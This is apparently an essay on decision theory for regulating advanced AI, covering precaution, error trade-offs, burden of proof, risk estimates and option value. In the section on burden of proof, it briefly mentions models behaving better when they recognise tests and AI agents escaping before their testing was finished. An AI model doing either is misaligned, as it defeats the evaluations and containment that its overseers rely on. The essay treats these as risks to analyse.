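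In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel responds to a broader version of the objection, which says that the weak form of the principle is trivial and the strong form contradicts itself. One common defence is to apply the principle only to harms for which there is some minimum of evidence. Steel points out that this fails whenever the harms of the precaution meet the same minimum, because the principle then recommends both taking the precaution and not taking it. Steel's answer relies on proportionality, which requires a precaution to fit the size of the risk. To be consistent, anyone who uses a version of the principle to justify a precaution must apply the same version to the precaution itself.

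The rule "restrict any activity that could lead to catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism" might apply to the release of a powerful AI system. The rule would still allow a requirement to test the system for three months, because it is hard to think of a plausible way for that testing to lead to a catastrophe. But it might forbid a permanent worldwide halt if governments had to threaten war to enforce it. Supporters of the halt would then need a milder precaution, or a version of the rule that requires stronger evidence of danger.

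This keeps the principle from contradicting itself, but what it restricts depends on what counts as a catastrophe. On the assumptions most generous to acceleration, a year's delay leads to 62 million deaths. If that is a catastrophe, the rule restricts both the release and the delay, and a regulator needs another way to decide. If only extinction counts, the rule allows the delay. Setting the threshold is therefore a rough way of comparing a with b, and people who disagree about that comparison will disagree about where to set it.

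### False alarms and misses

A regulator who decides on imperfect evidence may block a safe system, which is a false alarm with loss b, or allow a dangerous one, which is a miss with loss a. With the same evidence, the regulator can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms.

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists face this choice whenever they accept a hypothesis. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people should want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

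Some philosophers answer that scientists can avoid the problem by reporting a probability and letting others decide what to do with it. Even if they are right, this doesn't help a regulator, who has to allow the system or block it.

Scientific convention can also decide the burden of proof without anyone intending it. Many researchers accept a finding only if a result at least that strong would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. When they start by assuming a chemical is harmless, this convention protects its maker, because weak evidence of harm counts as no finding. It also protects the public from useless drugs, since drug trials start by assuming the drug doesn't work. Neither assumption takes the size of the losses into account. The weak precautionary principle partly corrects for this by letting a government act on evidence that falls short of the scientific standard.

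### How much difference evidence can make

Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to study tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar. The theory shows how the losses and the quality of the evidence combine, and economists have since applied it to the precautionary and innovation principles.

The first ingredient is a table of costs. These figures are invented:

| | Dangerous system | Safe system |
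|---|---|---|
| Block it | 2 | 2 |
| Release it | 102 | 1 |

Only the differences within each column matter. Loss a is 102 − 2 = 100, and loss b is 2 − 1 = 1. If blocking the system also does harm, for instance by driving customers to a less careful company, that harm goes in both cells of the top row. Adding 0.5 to each would lower a to 99.5 and raise b to 1.5, which would raise the break-even probability from about 1% to about 1.5%.

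The second ingredient is the quality of the evidence. Suppose a test gives each system a score, and dangerous systems tend to score higher. The test's discriminability, written d′, is the gap between the average scores of dangerous and safe systems, divided by the spread (standard deviation) of scores within each group. If each group's scores follow a bell curve, a dangerous system outscores a safe one about 76% of the time when d′ is 1 and about 98% of the time when d′ is 3.

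The regulator then compares how likely the observed score would be from a dangerous system and from a safe one. With p as the probability of danger before the test, the best rule is:

**Block the system if (likelihood of the score if dangerous) ÷ (likelihood if safe) > (1 − p)/p × b/a.**

The right-hand side is the ratio of the prior probabilities multiplied by the ratio of the losses. This rule is equivalent to updating the probability of danger on the test result and blocking the system if the updated probability is above b/(a + b), the usual break-even probability. If scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and safe systems average 0, the cutoff score is d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p × b/a]/d′, where ln is the natural logarithm.

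Suppose p is 10% and a is 100 times b. The right-hand side is then 9 × 0.01, or 0.09, so the regulator should block the system unless its score is at least 11 times as likely to come from a safe system as from a dangerous one. If d′ is 1, a score of 0, the average for a safe system, lowers the probability of danger only from 10% to 6.3%. The regulator should still block the system, because the break-even probability is about 1%. If d′ is 3, the same score lowers the probability to 0.12%, and the regulator should allow the system.

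The next table shows how often the best rule makes each mistake when p is 10%.

| a/b | Weak test (d′ = 1): safe systems blocked | Weak test: dangerous systems allowed | Strong test (d′ = 3): safe systems blocked | Strong test: dangerous systems allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 78% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 96% | 1.3% | 22% |
| 10 | 35% | 27% | 7% | 6% |
| 100 | 97% | 0.2% | 24% | 1% |
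| 1,000 | 100% | 0% | 53% | 0.1% |

(Figures of 0% and 100% in the weak-test columns are rounded.)

When the losses are very lopsided, a weak test hardly ever changes the decision. If *a* is 1,000 times *b*, the chance that the test's result would lead the regulator to allow a system is about one in 90,000, so the regulator should block the system at once instead of waiting for the result. If *b* is 100 times *a*, the regulator should allow it at once for the same reason. The same calculation shows that the weak precautionary principle and the weak innovation principle are both sound advice in these extreme cases.

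The case for acting without evidence weakens as tests improve. If a is 100 and b is 1, blocking every system has an expected loss of 0.9. The weak test lowers this to 0.893, which would hardly justify the test, but the strong test lowers it to 0.325. Anyone who wants to release more AI systems without more catastrophes therefore has a strong reason to pay for better tests.

Regulators can also make the losses less lopsided. More than 100 "regulatory sandboxes" around the world, mostly in finance, let companies try new products for a limited time on a limited number of customers. A small trial limits the harm that a bad product can do while the regulator gathers evidence. Sandboxes suit an AI system for reading X-rays better than the general-purpose model underneath it, because people may use that model in ways nobody has thought of, and a regulator can't estimate the losses from uses it can't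 list.

If d′ is 0, safe and dangerous systems score alike, so the decision depends only on p and the losses. Suppose two groups both put the probability of danger at 10%, but one thinks a is 8 times b and the other thinks it is 10 times b. Their break-even probabilities are 11.1% and 9.1%, so the first group wants to release every system and the second wants to block every system. With a strong test, both would make the same decision about most systems.

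The same thing happens when people don't trust a good test. If part of the public believes that AI companies rig their safety evaluations, then d′ is 0 for those people, whatever its true value. They will fall back on their own view of the losses, and publishing more test results won't bring them closer to anyone who disagrees.

The theory fails if either loss is infinite. An infinite a puts the cutoff so low that no score could justify a release. If b is infinite too, the ratio is undefined, as it was for Pascal's rival gods. Some people hold what psychologists call protected values, which they refuse to trade for anything, whereas expected-loss reasoning assumes that some gain can justify a small enough chance of the worst outcome. People with opposite protected values can each reach a clear verdict, but no evidence about AI could make them agree.

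### How drug regulators could price both mistakes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes companies prove that their drugs work. Under the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked what that figure should be if regulators counted both the harm from approving a useless drug and the harm from rejecting one that works. An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) sets out the method.

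They took the loss to a patient from a useless drug to be the harm of its side effects. They put this at 0.07 for every drug, on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death. For the loss from rejecting a drug that works, they used the severity of the disease:

**severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people living with the disease)**

A year lived with disability counts for more when the disability is worse. The figures came from a study of disease in the United States in 2010. The researchers also counted harm during the trial, because some volunteers receive a useless drug and everyone else waits longer for one that works. They assumed that half of all drugs entering a trial are effective, and looked for the trial size and pass mark with the smallest expected loss.

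| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

In the final version, the best figure was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The standard 2.5% is therefore much too strict for the deadliest diseases and too lax for some milder ones. Patients with pancreatic cancer lose about ten times as much from missing a good drug as from taking a useless one, so after the trial, regulators should approve the drug unless it is more than 91% likely to be useless. For prostate cancer, the cutoff is about 42%. The trials for severe diseases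 are also smaller, because waiting for more evidence does more harm.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that half of the drugs work. If 60% did, the best figure for pancreatic cancer would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. But the share of drugs in trials that work also depends on how strict the approval standard is. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) cites an estimate that companies abandon 30,000 candidates for every drug that reaches a late-stage trial, and warns that a lenient regulator might attract many of the abandoned candidates. If only a tenth of the drugs in trials worked, the best figure for a pancreatic cancer trial of the same size would fall to about 9%. A regulator who loosens the standard therefore has to allow for what companies will submit in response.

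Regulators have been slow to use such calculations but are starting to. The ideas are more than 60 years old, but *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) found that drug developers had hardly used them until recently. Under draft FDA guidance, companies may in some cases agree with the agency on a trial design that is not tied to a fixed rate of false approvals, though they have to justify the design in other ways, according to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026).

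AI regulators have a harder job than drug regulators, who can use thousands of past trials to estimate how often drugs fail and can withdraw a drug that turns out to be harmful. AI regulators have no record of past superintelligences from which to estimate p or d′, and they couldn't withdraw one that had killed everyone. But the drug study shows that a regulator can place the burden of proof on companies without requiring the same amount of proof from every company.

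### Who must prove what before a frontier model

The company that builds a model can usually test it more cheaply and thoroughly than anyone else. This is a good reason to make the company produce the evidence, as Sachs recommends, whether the danger is large or small. An outside auditor may still have to run or check the tests, because a company that wants to release its model has a reason to make them easy to pass.

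How much the evidence has to show depends on the losses and on where people start. On the assumptions most generous to acceleration, which count only people alive today, the break-even probability for a one-year delay was 0.76%. If a year's delay would prevent the catastrophe, the requirements are:

| Probability of danger before testing | What the test results have to show |
|---|---|
| 20% | To justify release: results 33 times likelier from a safe model than from a dangerous one |
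| 5% | To justify release: results 7 times likelier from a safe model |
| 0.5% | To justify delay: results 1.5 times likelier from a dangerous model |
| 0.05% | To justify delay: results 15 times likelier from a dangerous model |

The burden of proof falls on the company in the top two rows and on its critics in the bottom two. People who argue about who should bear it are therefore often arguing about p. The company has to prove only that the danger is below 0.76%, not that its model is perfectly safe.

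An ordinary good result may not be enough to show that. If d′ is 1, a safe model is only 1.6 times as likely as a dangerous one to get the average score for safe models, and a 5% danger requires a ratio of 7. If d′ is 3, the safe model is 90 times as likely to get that score. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would reduce d′, so a company that relies on good behaviour in tests also needs evidence that the model would behave the same way outside them.

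Before training, the company has no finished model to test and can offer only forecasts and results from smaller models. This evidence probably has a lower d′, so the decision to train depends more on the prior probability and the losses. But most models can do far less harm in a secure data centre than after release, so a company that shows it can prevent theft and escape has reduced *a* for the training stage and can leave much of the remaining proof until release. This works less well for a model that might break out before its developers have finished testing it, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

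Another problem with judging models one at a time, according to the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, is that a precautionary rule may permit each new model but forbid the whole series. Suppose a rule blocks any model with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and companies release 20 models that each carry an independent 0.1% chance. Every model passes, but together they carry a risk of about 2%. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will choose to look at the whole series. Comparing expected losses model by model helps, because a model that is barely better than the last one has a small b, and even a 0.1% risk may then be too high.

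Regulators also bear a burden of proof. Under Steel's test, a government that wants to delay a release for three months should check whether the delay would do comparable harm, and it could probably do so quickly. A government that wants to halt all frontier training for decades would have to show much more, including how it would enforce the halt without a war and what would happen to patients waiting for cures.

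## Choosing when nobody agrees on the probabilities

The calculations so far assumed a probability of danger. Published estimates of that probability differ by a factor of 100 or more, and months of debate between forecasters have changed few minds. Some critics conclude that governments should ignore the estimates. Decision theorists have rules for choosing without any probability, and one of these is the asymmetric-loss argument in its simplest form.

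### What the published estimates measure

The best-known figure comes from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Grace, who leads the survey, explains its methods in the group's *FAQ*. Her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered a question about how likely future AI progress was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

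In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, spent months trying to persuade one another. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) call it the most elaborate exercise of its kind in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The institute's newer figures, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from an expert panel surveyed in May and June 2026.

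Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could read one another's reasons between rounds. A later revision of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the average forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions.

| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
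|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | median 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | median 2% |
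| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | median 10% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100, AI's share | about 3% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, for example, from AI with dangerous capabilities, within five years | mean 21.5% |

The last figure is the highest because it covers much smaller disasters. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so someone could consistently believe both the 21.5% and the 3%.

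Individual researchers often give higher figures for extinction. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the probability at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science gave a figure above 10% for the next decade. Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them.

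The answers also depend on who responds. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, who had chosen to spend their time on the subject, gave a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question as the 1,321 researchers. Critics have suspected a similar bias in the AI Impacts survey, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected to how it framed its questions. Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that researchers who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that worried researchers didn't push the median up. It gives less reason to trust the 5% itself, which may be what many people write when they mean "unlikely but possible".

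A single survey can support opposite policies. On the earlier assumptions, which favoured acceleration, a ten-year delay that would prevent the catastrophe breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 7.6%. The delay is worthwhile at the surveyed researchers' mean estimate, which is above 7.6%, but not at their median, which is below it. Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because expected loss averages over the possibilities, but a minority of very high answers can raise the mean a lot.

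None of these figures is quite the p in the two-by-two table, which is the chance that building now leads to catastrophe. A forecast for 2100 includes the forecaster's guess about what people will do to prevent the disaster. One reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay compared this to forecasting an asteroid strike. If everyone expects engineers to deflect the asteroid, the forecast risk is close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection.

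The 2026 panel comes closest to what the table needs because it gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress, which differ by 8 percentage points. Slowing down would reduce the risk by that much only if speed itself causes the extra danger and the policy could make rapid progress slow. The panel's members, including the optimists, did agree that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt.

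### Whether the estimates should guide policy

Forecasters can defend a probability by pointing to past cases, to a theory or to their own record. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that all three fail for extinction from AI. Insurers can predict car accidents from thousands of earlier ones, and astronomers can combine data on small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the chance of a large one. Nobody has comparable data or theory for superintelligence. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low probability of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to today's technology.

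A good forecasting record doesn't help much either. Kapoor and Narayanan imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, reliably showing that the first is better would take about 100 million forecasts. So someone could have an excellent record and still say 1% when the true probability is one in a million. The rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says zero and turns out wrong, which encourages unsure forecasters to choose a figure at the high end of their range.

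Kapoor and Narayanan think a government needs better reasons than a guess before it restricts people's freedom. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development.

Grace replies that policies are bets on guesses about the future anyway. A government that thinks a is 100 times b and lets companies go ahead is acting as if the danger were below 1%, whether or not anyone has written the number down. The same arithmetic applies to the heads of AI companies, some of whom have put the risk at 10% to 25%, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*. If they go ahead at 10%, they are acting as if a were less than 9 times b, and at 25%, less than 3 times. (They may think a is small because someone else would build the same thing.)

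You can't infer how likely someone thinks catastrophe is from the policy they prefer unless you also know how large they think the losses are. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher might favour this because they think catastrophe is likely, or because they think a slowdown would do little harm.

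Grace's reply exposes a gap in Kapoor and Narayanan's position, though it doesn't make the estimates more accurate, and she herself treats them as rough guesses. Kapoor and Narayanan can recommend their policies without estimating a probability, because those policies help even if the risk is negligible. But to oppose restrictions, they must either estimate one or rely on their claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk. Another reader pointed out that this claim is also a forecast without a track record.

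They answer in a footnote that the burden of evidence falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. This is a reasonable political principle, but people who never agreed to live with the risk from AI could also ask companies for better reasons than a guess.

A product manager at Metaculus, in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), defended forecasts because they show who keeps making accurate predictions about AI progress. Kapoor and Narayanan already accept forecasts of AI progress. A good record on those forecasts is some reason to trust a forecaster about when superintelligence will arrive, but much less reason to trust them about whether it will kill everyone.

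### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that uncertainty was a reason to go ahead with AI. Cowen (2023) wrote in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely, and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

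Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander wrote that if astronomers spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but that uncertainty would not be a reason to relax.

Alexander looked for a better version of the argument and rejected the ones he found. One could argue that no major invention has ever wiped out humanity, but also that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors. Listing 100 things the aliens might want doesn't show that the chance of death is 1%, because the items need not be equally likely. Cowen's remark about specific scenarios has a similar weakness. If AI could kill everyone in 50 separate ways, each with a probability of 0.2%,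 each would be unlikely but the total probability would be 10%.

Cowen had a better argument, which doesn't appeal to ignorance and so isn't an example of the fallacy Alexander named. He thought the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, so holding AI back could not preserve it, and that AI might help with other existential risks. These are reasons to think that a is smaller and b is larger than advocates of restraint suppose. They weaken the case for restraint, but the probability still has to be estimated.

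Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He added that anyone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability, and that any other figure needs a specific argument. But the 50% depends on how someone divides the possibilities. If the possibilities are "dangerous" and "safe", each gets a half. If AI might kill everyone, enrich everyone or change very little, catastrophe gets a third. Alexander found the same problem in the list of aliens' motives.

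### Maximin and minimax regret

Two well-known rules don't require probabilities. **Maximin** selects the act whose worst outcome is least bad. Pachur and colleagues called this rule minimax in their study of drug side effects. **Minimax regret**, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the act whose largest regret is smallest. An act's regret in a given state is how much worse its outcome is than that of the best act available in that state.

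The losses a and b are already regrets, because each measures how much worse one act turns out than the other in the same state. The largest regret is a for going ahead and b for holding back, so minimax regret favours holding back exactly when a is larger than b. This is the asymmetric-loss argument without a probability. Comparing expected losses gives the same result when the probability of danger is one half, because a and b then get equal weight. Anyone who relies on the argument without a probability is therefore choosing as if danger and safety were equally likely, even if all the evidence supports one over the other.

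Maximin requires the outcomes themselves. Suppose that the world without advanced AI is worth 0 whether or not building it would have been dangerous.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | −a | +b | −a |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin favours holding back whenever a is positive, even if b is a thousand times larger. Someone who always followed it would not cross a quiet road to collect a fortune, because a car might hit them.

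Minimax regret seems more balanced because it takes missed benefits into account, but it has a serious flaw. The statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954 that adding an option nobody chooses can change which of the other options wins. Suppose a government first considers only going ahead and holding back, and then somebody proposes going faster. Going faster is disastrous if AI is dangerous but brings an extra gain of 50 if it is safe, shown below as a negative loss.

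| | Loss if dangerous | Loss if safe | Largest regret with two options | Largest regret with three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 60 | **60** | 110 |
| Go | 100 | 0 | 100 | **100** |
| Go faster | 200 | −50 | | 200 |

With two options, the rule selects holding, because its largest regret is 60 and that of going is 100. Once going faster is available, the best result in the safe state is −50, so the regret in that state rises from 60 to 110 for holding and from 0 to 50 for going. The largest regret of going is still 100, in the dangerous state. The rule now selects going, although nothing about going or holding has changed and nobody wants to go faster.

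A lobbyist could exploit this by proposing an extreme option, and so could advocates of restraint. For example, if the losses are (60, 0) for going and (0, 100) for holding, the rule selects go, but adding a total ban with losses of (−50, 200) switches the choice to hold.

Expected loss doesn't have this flaw. In the table's example, holding is better than going when the probability of danger is above 37.5%, whatever other options are available. Of the three options, going faster is best below 33.3%, and going is best only between 33.3% and 37.5%.

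### When maximin is reasonable

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a limited use of maximin in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Adapting conditions from John Rawls, he argued that the rule is reasonable when all of the following are true:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to discount the ones they have.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
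3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the estimates, AI meets the first condition. That is awkward for them because they oppose restrictions, and maximin would justify stricter ones than most of the estimates would.

Whether AI meets the second condition depends on how long the restraint lasts and who is deciding. A healthy person might not mind getting the benefits of AI a year late, but a patient with a fatal disease would mind a great deal. A permanent halt fails the condition for almost everyone, since few people care so little about curing disease that they would give it up.

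The third condition causes trouble when holding back could also end in catastrophe, for example if a pandemic that superintelligence would have stopped kills everyone. If the worst outcome of both acts is extinction, maximin ranks them equally, and neither guarantees an acceptable minimum. Gardiner's conditions then support neither restraint nor acceleration, and the decision-maker has to ask which catastrophe is more likely.

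The fourth condition might restore the case for a short delay. A one-year delay would cause extinction only if the pandemic arrived just when one more year of AI progress would have saved humanity. That is less realistic than a story in which humanity never builds the AI it needs, so maximin is easier to defend for a short delay than for a permanent halt. But judging which stories are realistic means roughly judging their probability, so even this careful version of maximin requires some information about how likely the outcomes are.

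### Using a range of probabilities

People who can't agree on one probability may still agree on a range. If the whole range is above the break-even point, b/(a + b), holding back has the smaller expected loss at every value in it, and the argument for restraint succeeds. If the whole range is below that point, the argument for going ahead succeeds. If the break-even point falls inside the range, neither argument succeeds.

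We can take the two medians from the 2022 tournament, 0.38% and 3%, as the ends of the range and treat them as if they measured the danger from building now. The losses for a one-year delay were 8.1 billion lives and 62 million lives.

| Assumptions about a one-year delay | Break-even probability | Result for a range of 0.38% to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| It would prevent the catastrophe, and only people alive today count | 0.76% | Not settled |
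| It would prevent the catastrophe, and extinction counts for 100 times as much | about 0.008% | Hold back |
| It would prevent one catastrophe in 50, and only people alive today count | about 28% | Go ahead |

The superforecasters and the AI experts would have to resolve their disagreement only in the first case. In the other two, the answer would stay the same even if their estimates were much further apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and 11 people concerned about AI put it at 20%. Both groups should still hold back in the second case and go ahead in the third. They would do better to discuss what a delay would achieve and whose lives count than to keep debating the probability.

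When the break-even point falls inside the range, some philosophers say that either act is permissible. Others judge each act by the probability in the range that makes it look worst, which is the highest value, H, for going ahead and the lowest, L, for holding back. By this rule, holding back is better if H × a is greater than (1 − L) × b. If a is 10, b is 1 and the range is 1% to 9.5%, then H × a is 0.95 and (1 − L) × b is 0.99, so going ahead is slightly better.

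The answer changes if the rule compares outcomes, as maximin does, instead of regrets. Holding back is worth 0 at every probability, while going ahead is worth slightly less than 0 when the danger is 9.5%, so the rule favors holding back. If the range runs from 0% to 100%, the version that compares regrets becomes minimax regret and the version that compares outcomes becomes maximin. Both are therefore special cases in which people treat every probability as equally open, which very few of the forecasters above would do.

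A government that can't narrow the range of estimates can look for a policy whose break-even point lies outside it. With the invented figures used earlier, funding safety research is better than doing nothing if the danger is above 0.01%, a twelfth of the sceptics' estimate.

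## Irreversible choices and the value of waiting to learn

A government that can't settle on a probability this year may know more next year. The two-by-two table leaves this out because it treats the choice between going ahead and holding back as one made only once. People who hold back can often go ahead later, but going ahead is sometimes irreversible.

### Option value

Economists studied this difference in the 1970s, in decisions about wild land. Suppose a dam in a valley would bring slightly more benefit, on average, than leaving the valley alone, but nobody knows how much future generations will value the wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a similar argument published the same year, showed that comparing the two averages makes the dam look better than it is. A government that waits can still build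 the dam once it knows more, but it can't undo the flooding if it later learns that the wilderness was worth more. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known option value, or quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it arises only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible act and an opportunity to learn.

In an example with invented numbers, building advanced AI gains 20 if the AI is safe and loses 100 if it is dangerous. The chance of danger is 10%, and never building it is worth 0.

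- value of building now = 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8

The break-even probability is 20/120, or 16.7%, so building is the better choice in the two-by-two table. But suppose people can also wait a year and study the system. Waiting cuts the gain to 18 because the benefits arrive later. If AI is dangerous, researchers discover this with probability s, in which case nobody builds it.

- value of waiting = 0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × (1 − s) × 100 = 6.2 + 10s

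| Chance of detecting the danger (s) | Value of waiting | Value of building now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.2 | 8 |
| 18% | 8 | 8 |
| 50% | 11.2 | 8 |
| 100% | 16.2 | 8 |

Waiting is better if the research has more than an 18% chance of detecting the danger, so research that missed it four times out of five would still justify the delay. If the research also wrongly flagged a tenth of safe systems as dangerous, the chance of detection would have to exceed 34%.

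"Let's wait until we know more" therefore leaves out both the chance of danger and the chance that waiting would reveal it. If the chance of danger in this example were 5%, the research would have to detect a real danger at least 38% of the time to justify the wait. At 1%, even perfect research wouldn't be enough, because the delay would lose more than the research could save.

The prospect of learning can also favour building AI eventually. If the chance of danger were 30%, building now would be worth −16, and someone who had to decide once and for all would never build. But if research would detect a real danger more than 58% of the time, waiting and then building if no danger appears would be better than never building.

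All of this depends on the harm being irreversible. If people could learn that a system was dangerous by running it, and switch it off after only 5 units of damage, building now would be worth 17.5, more than waiting for perfect research.

### When the prospect of learning justifies more caution

Most real choices include the option of building only part of a project. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value change when developers can do this.

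Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* how much of a possibly toxic product a society should use while scientists are still studying it. They compared two societies that face the same risk but expect to learn different amounts about it. They write that more scientific uncertainty should lead to more caution, where "more scientific uncertainty" means that people expect their beliefs to change more as evidence arrives.

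In their model, society uses an amount c₁ of the product now and c₂ later. The total harm is x × (δc₁ + c₂), where x is the unknown toxicity and δ is the share of the earlier use that is still harmful. Society learns something about x before it chooses c₂.

Better information has two opposite effects on c₁, the amount of the product people use today. People can adjust their later use to the evidence, which makes them better off on average and less worried about using the product now. But their later exposure will also depend on what the scientists find, which makes the future more variable and gives people a reason to cut back today.

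Which effect is stronger depends on the utility function v, which describes how much people value each level of consumption. Risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much they dislike risk. Prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly they save when their future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues found the following condition:

**Better information justifies less use today if prudence is more than twice risk aversion (P > 2A).**

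The condition gives a definite answer when the risk is small or when toxicity can take only two values. For other risks, it does so only if the utility function makes risk tolerance linear in consumption. Otherwise, better information can justify either more use or less.

If people are equally averse to risking a given share of their wealth however rich they are, the condition holds only if their relative risk aversion is below 1, meaning they would accept an even chance of doubling or halving their consumption. Strangely, a society too cautious to take that bet should use more of the product today if it expects to learn more. Published estimates of relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100, so economists can't say whether the condition holds.

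When the condition is met, the case for caution is stronger if past use is irreversible, meaning that society can't remove the product faster than it decays. In a simulation with relative risk aversion of 0.5, better information cut current use from 10 to 4 without this constraint and to less than 2 with it. When relative risk aversion was 2, better information raised current use without the constraint, but could raise or lower it with the constraint.

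The model suits harms that build up with use, such as workers gradually losing skills they hand over to AI. A single catastrophe is closer to the example with 20 and 100, where people care only about the average outcome and the irreversible act is all or nothing. There, the prospect of learning favours waiting without any condition on prudence, if the delay itself doesn't lose too much.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

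In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman apply option value directly to AI. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the industries that have switched can't switch back.

An industry should switch when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck. That loss is the chance of a disaster now, times the chance that the industry can't switch back, times the harm if it can't. Each year without a disaster makes a disaster less likely, so the safest industries should switch first and the rest follow, slowly at first and then faster.

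In their illustration, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%, and if one is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology can't go back, and the damage is one to five times what an industry produces. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one will ever happen has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

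In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay loses relatively little. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the output, a better technology should spread faster.

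Their results rely on the assumption that society learns about the danger simply as time passes, no matter how few industries use the technology. They acknowledge that early adoption might itself teach people about misuse, which could justify trying the technology in a few places.

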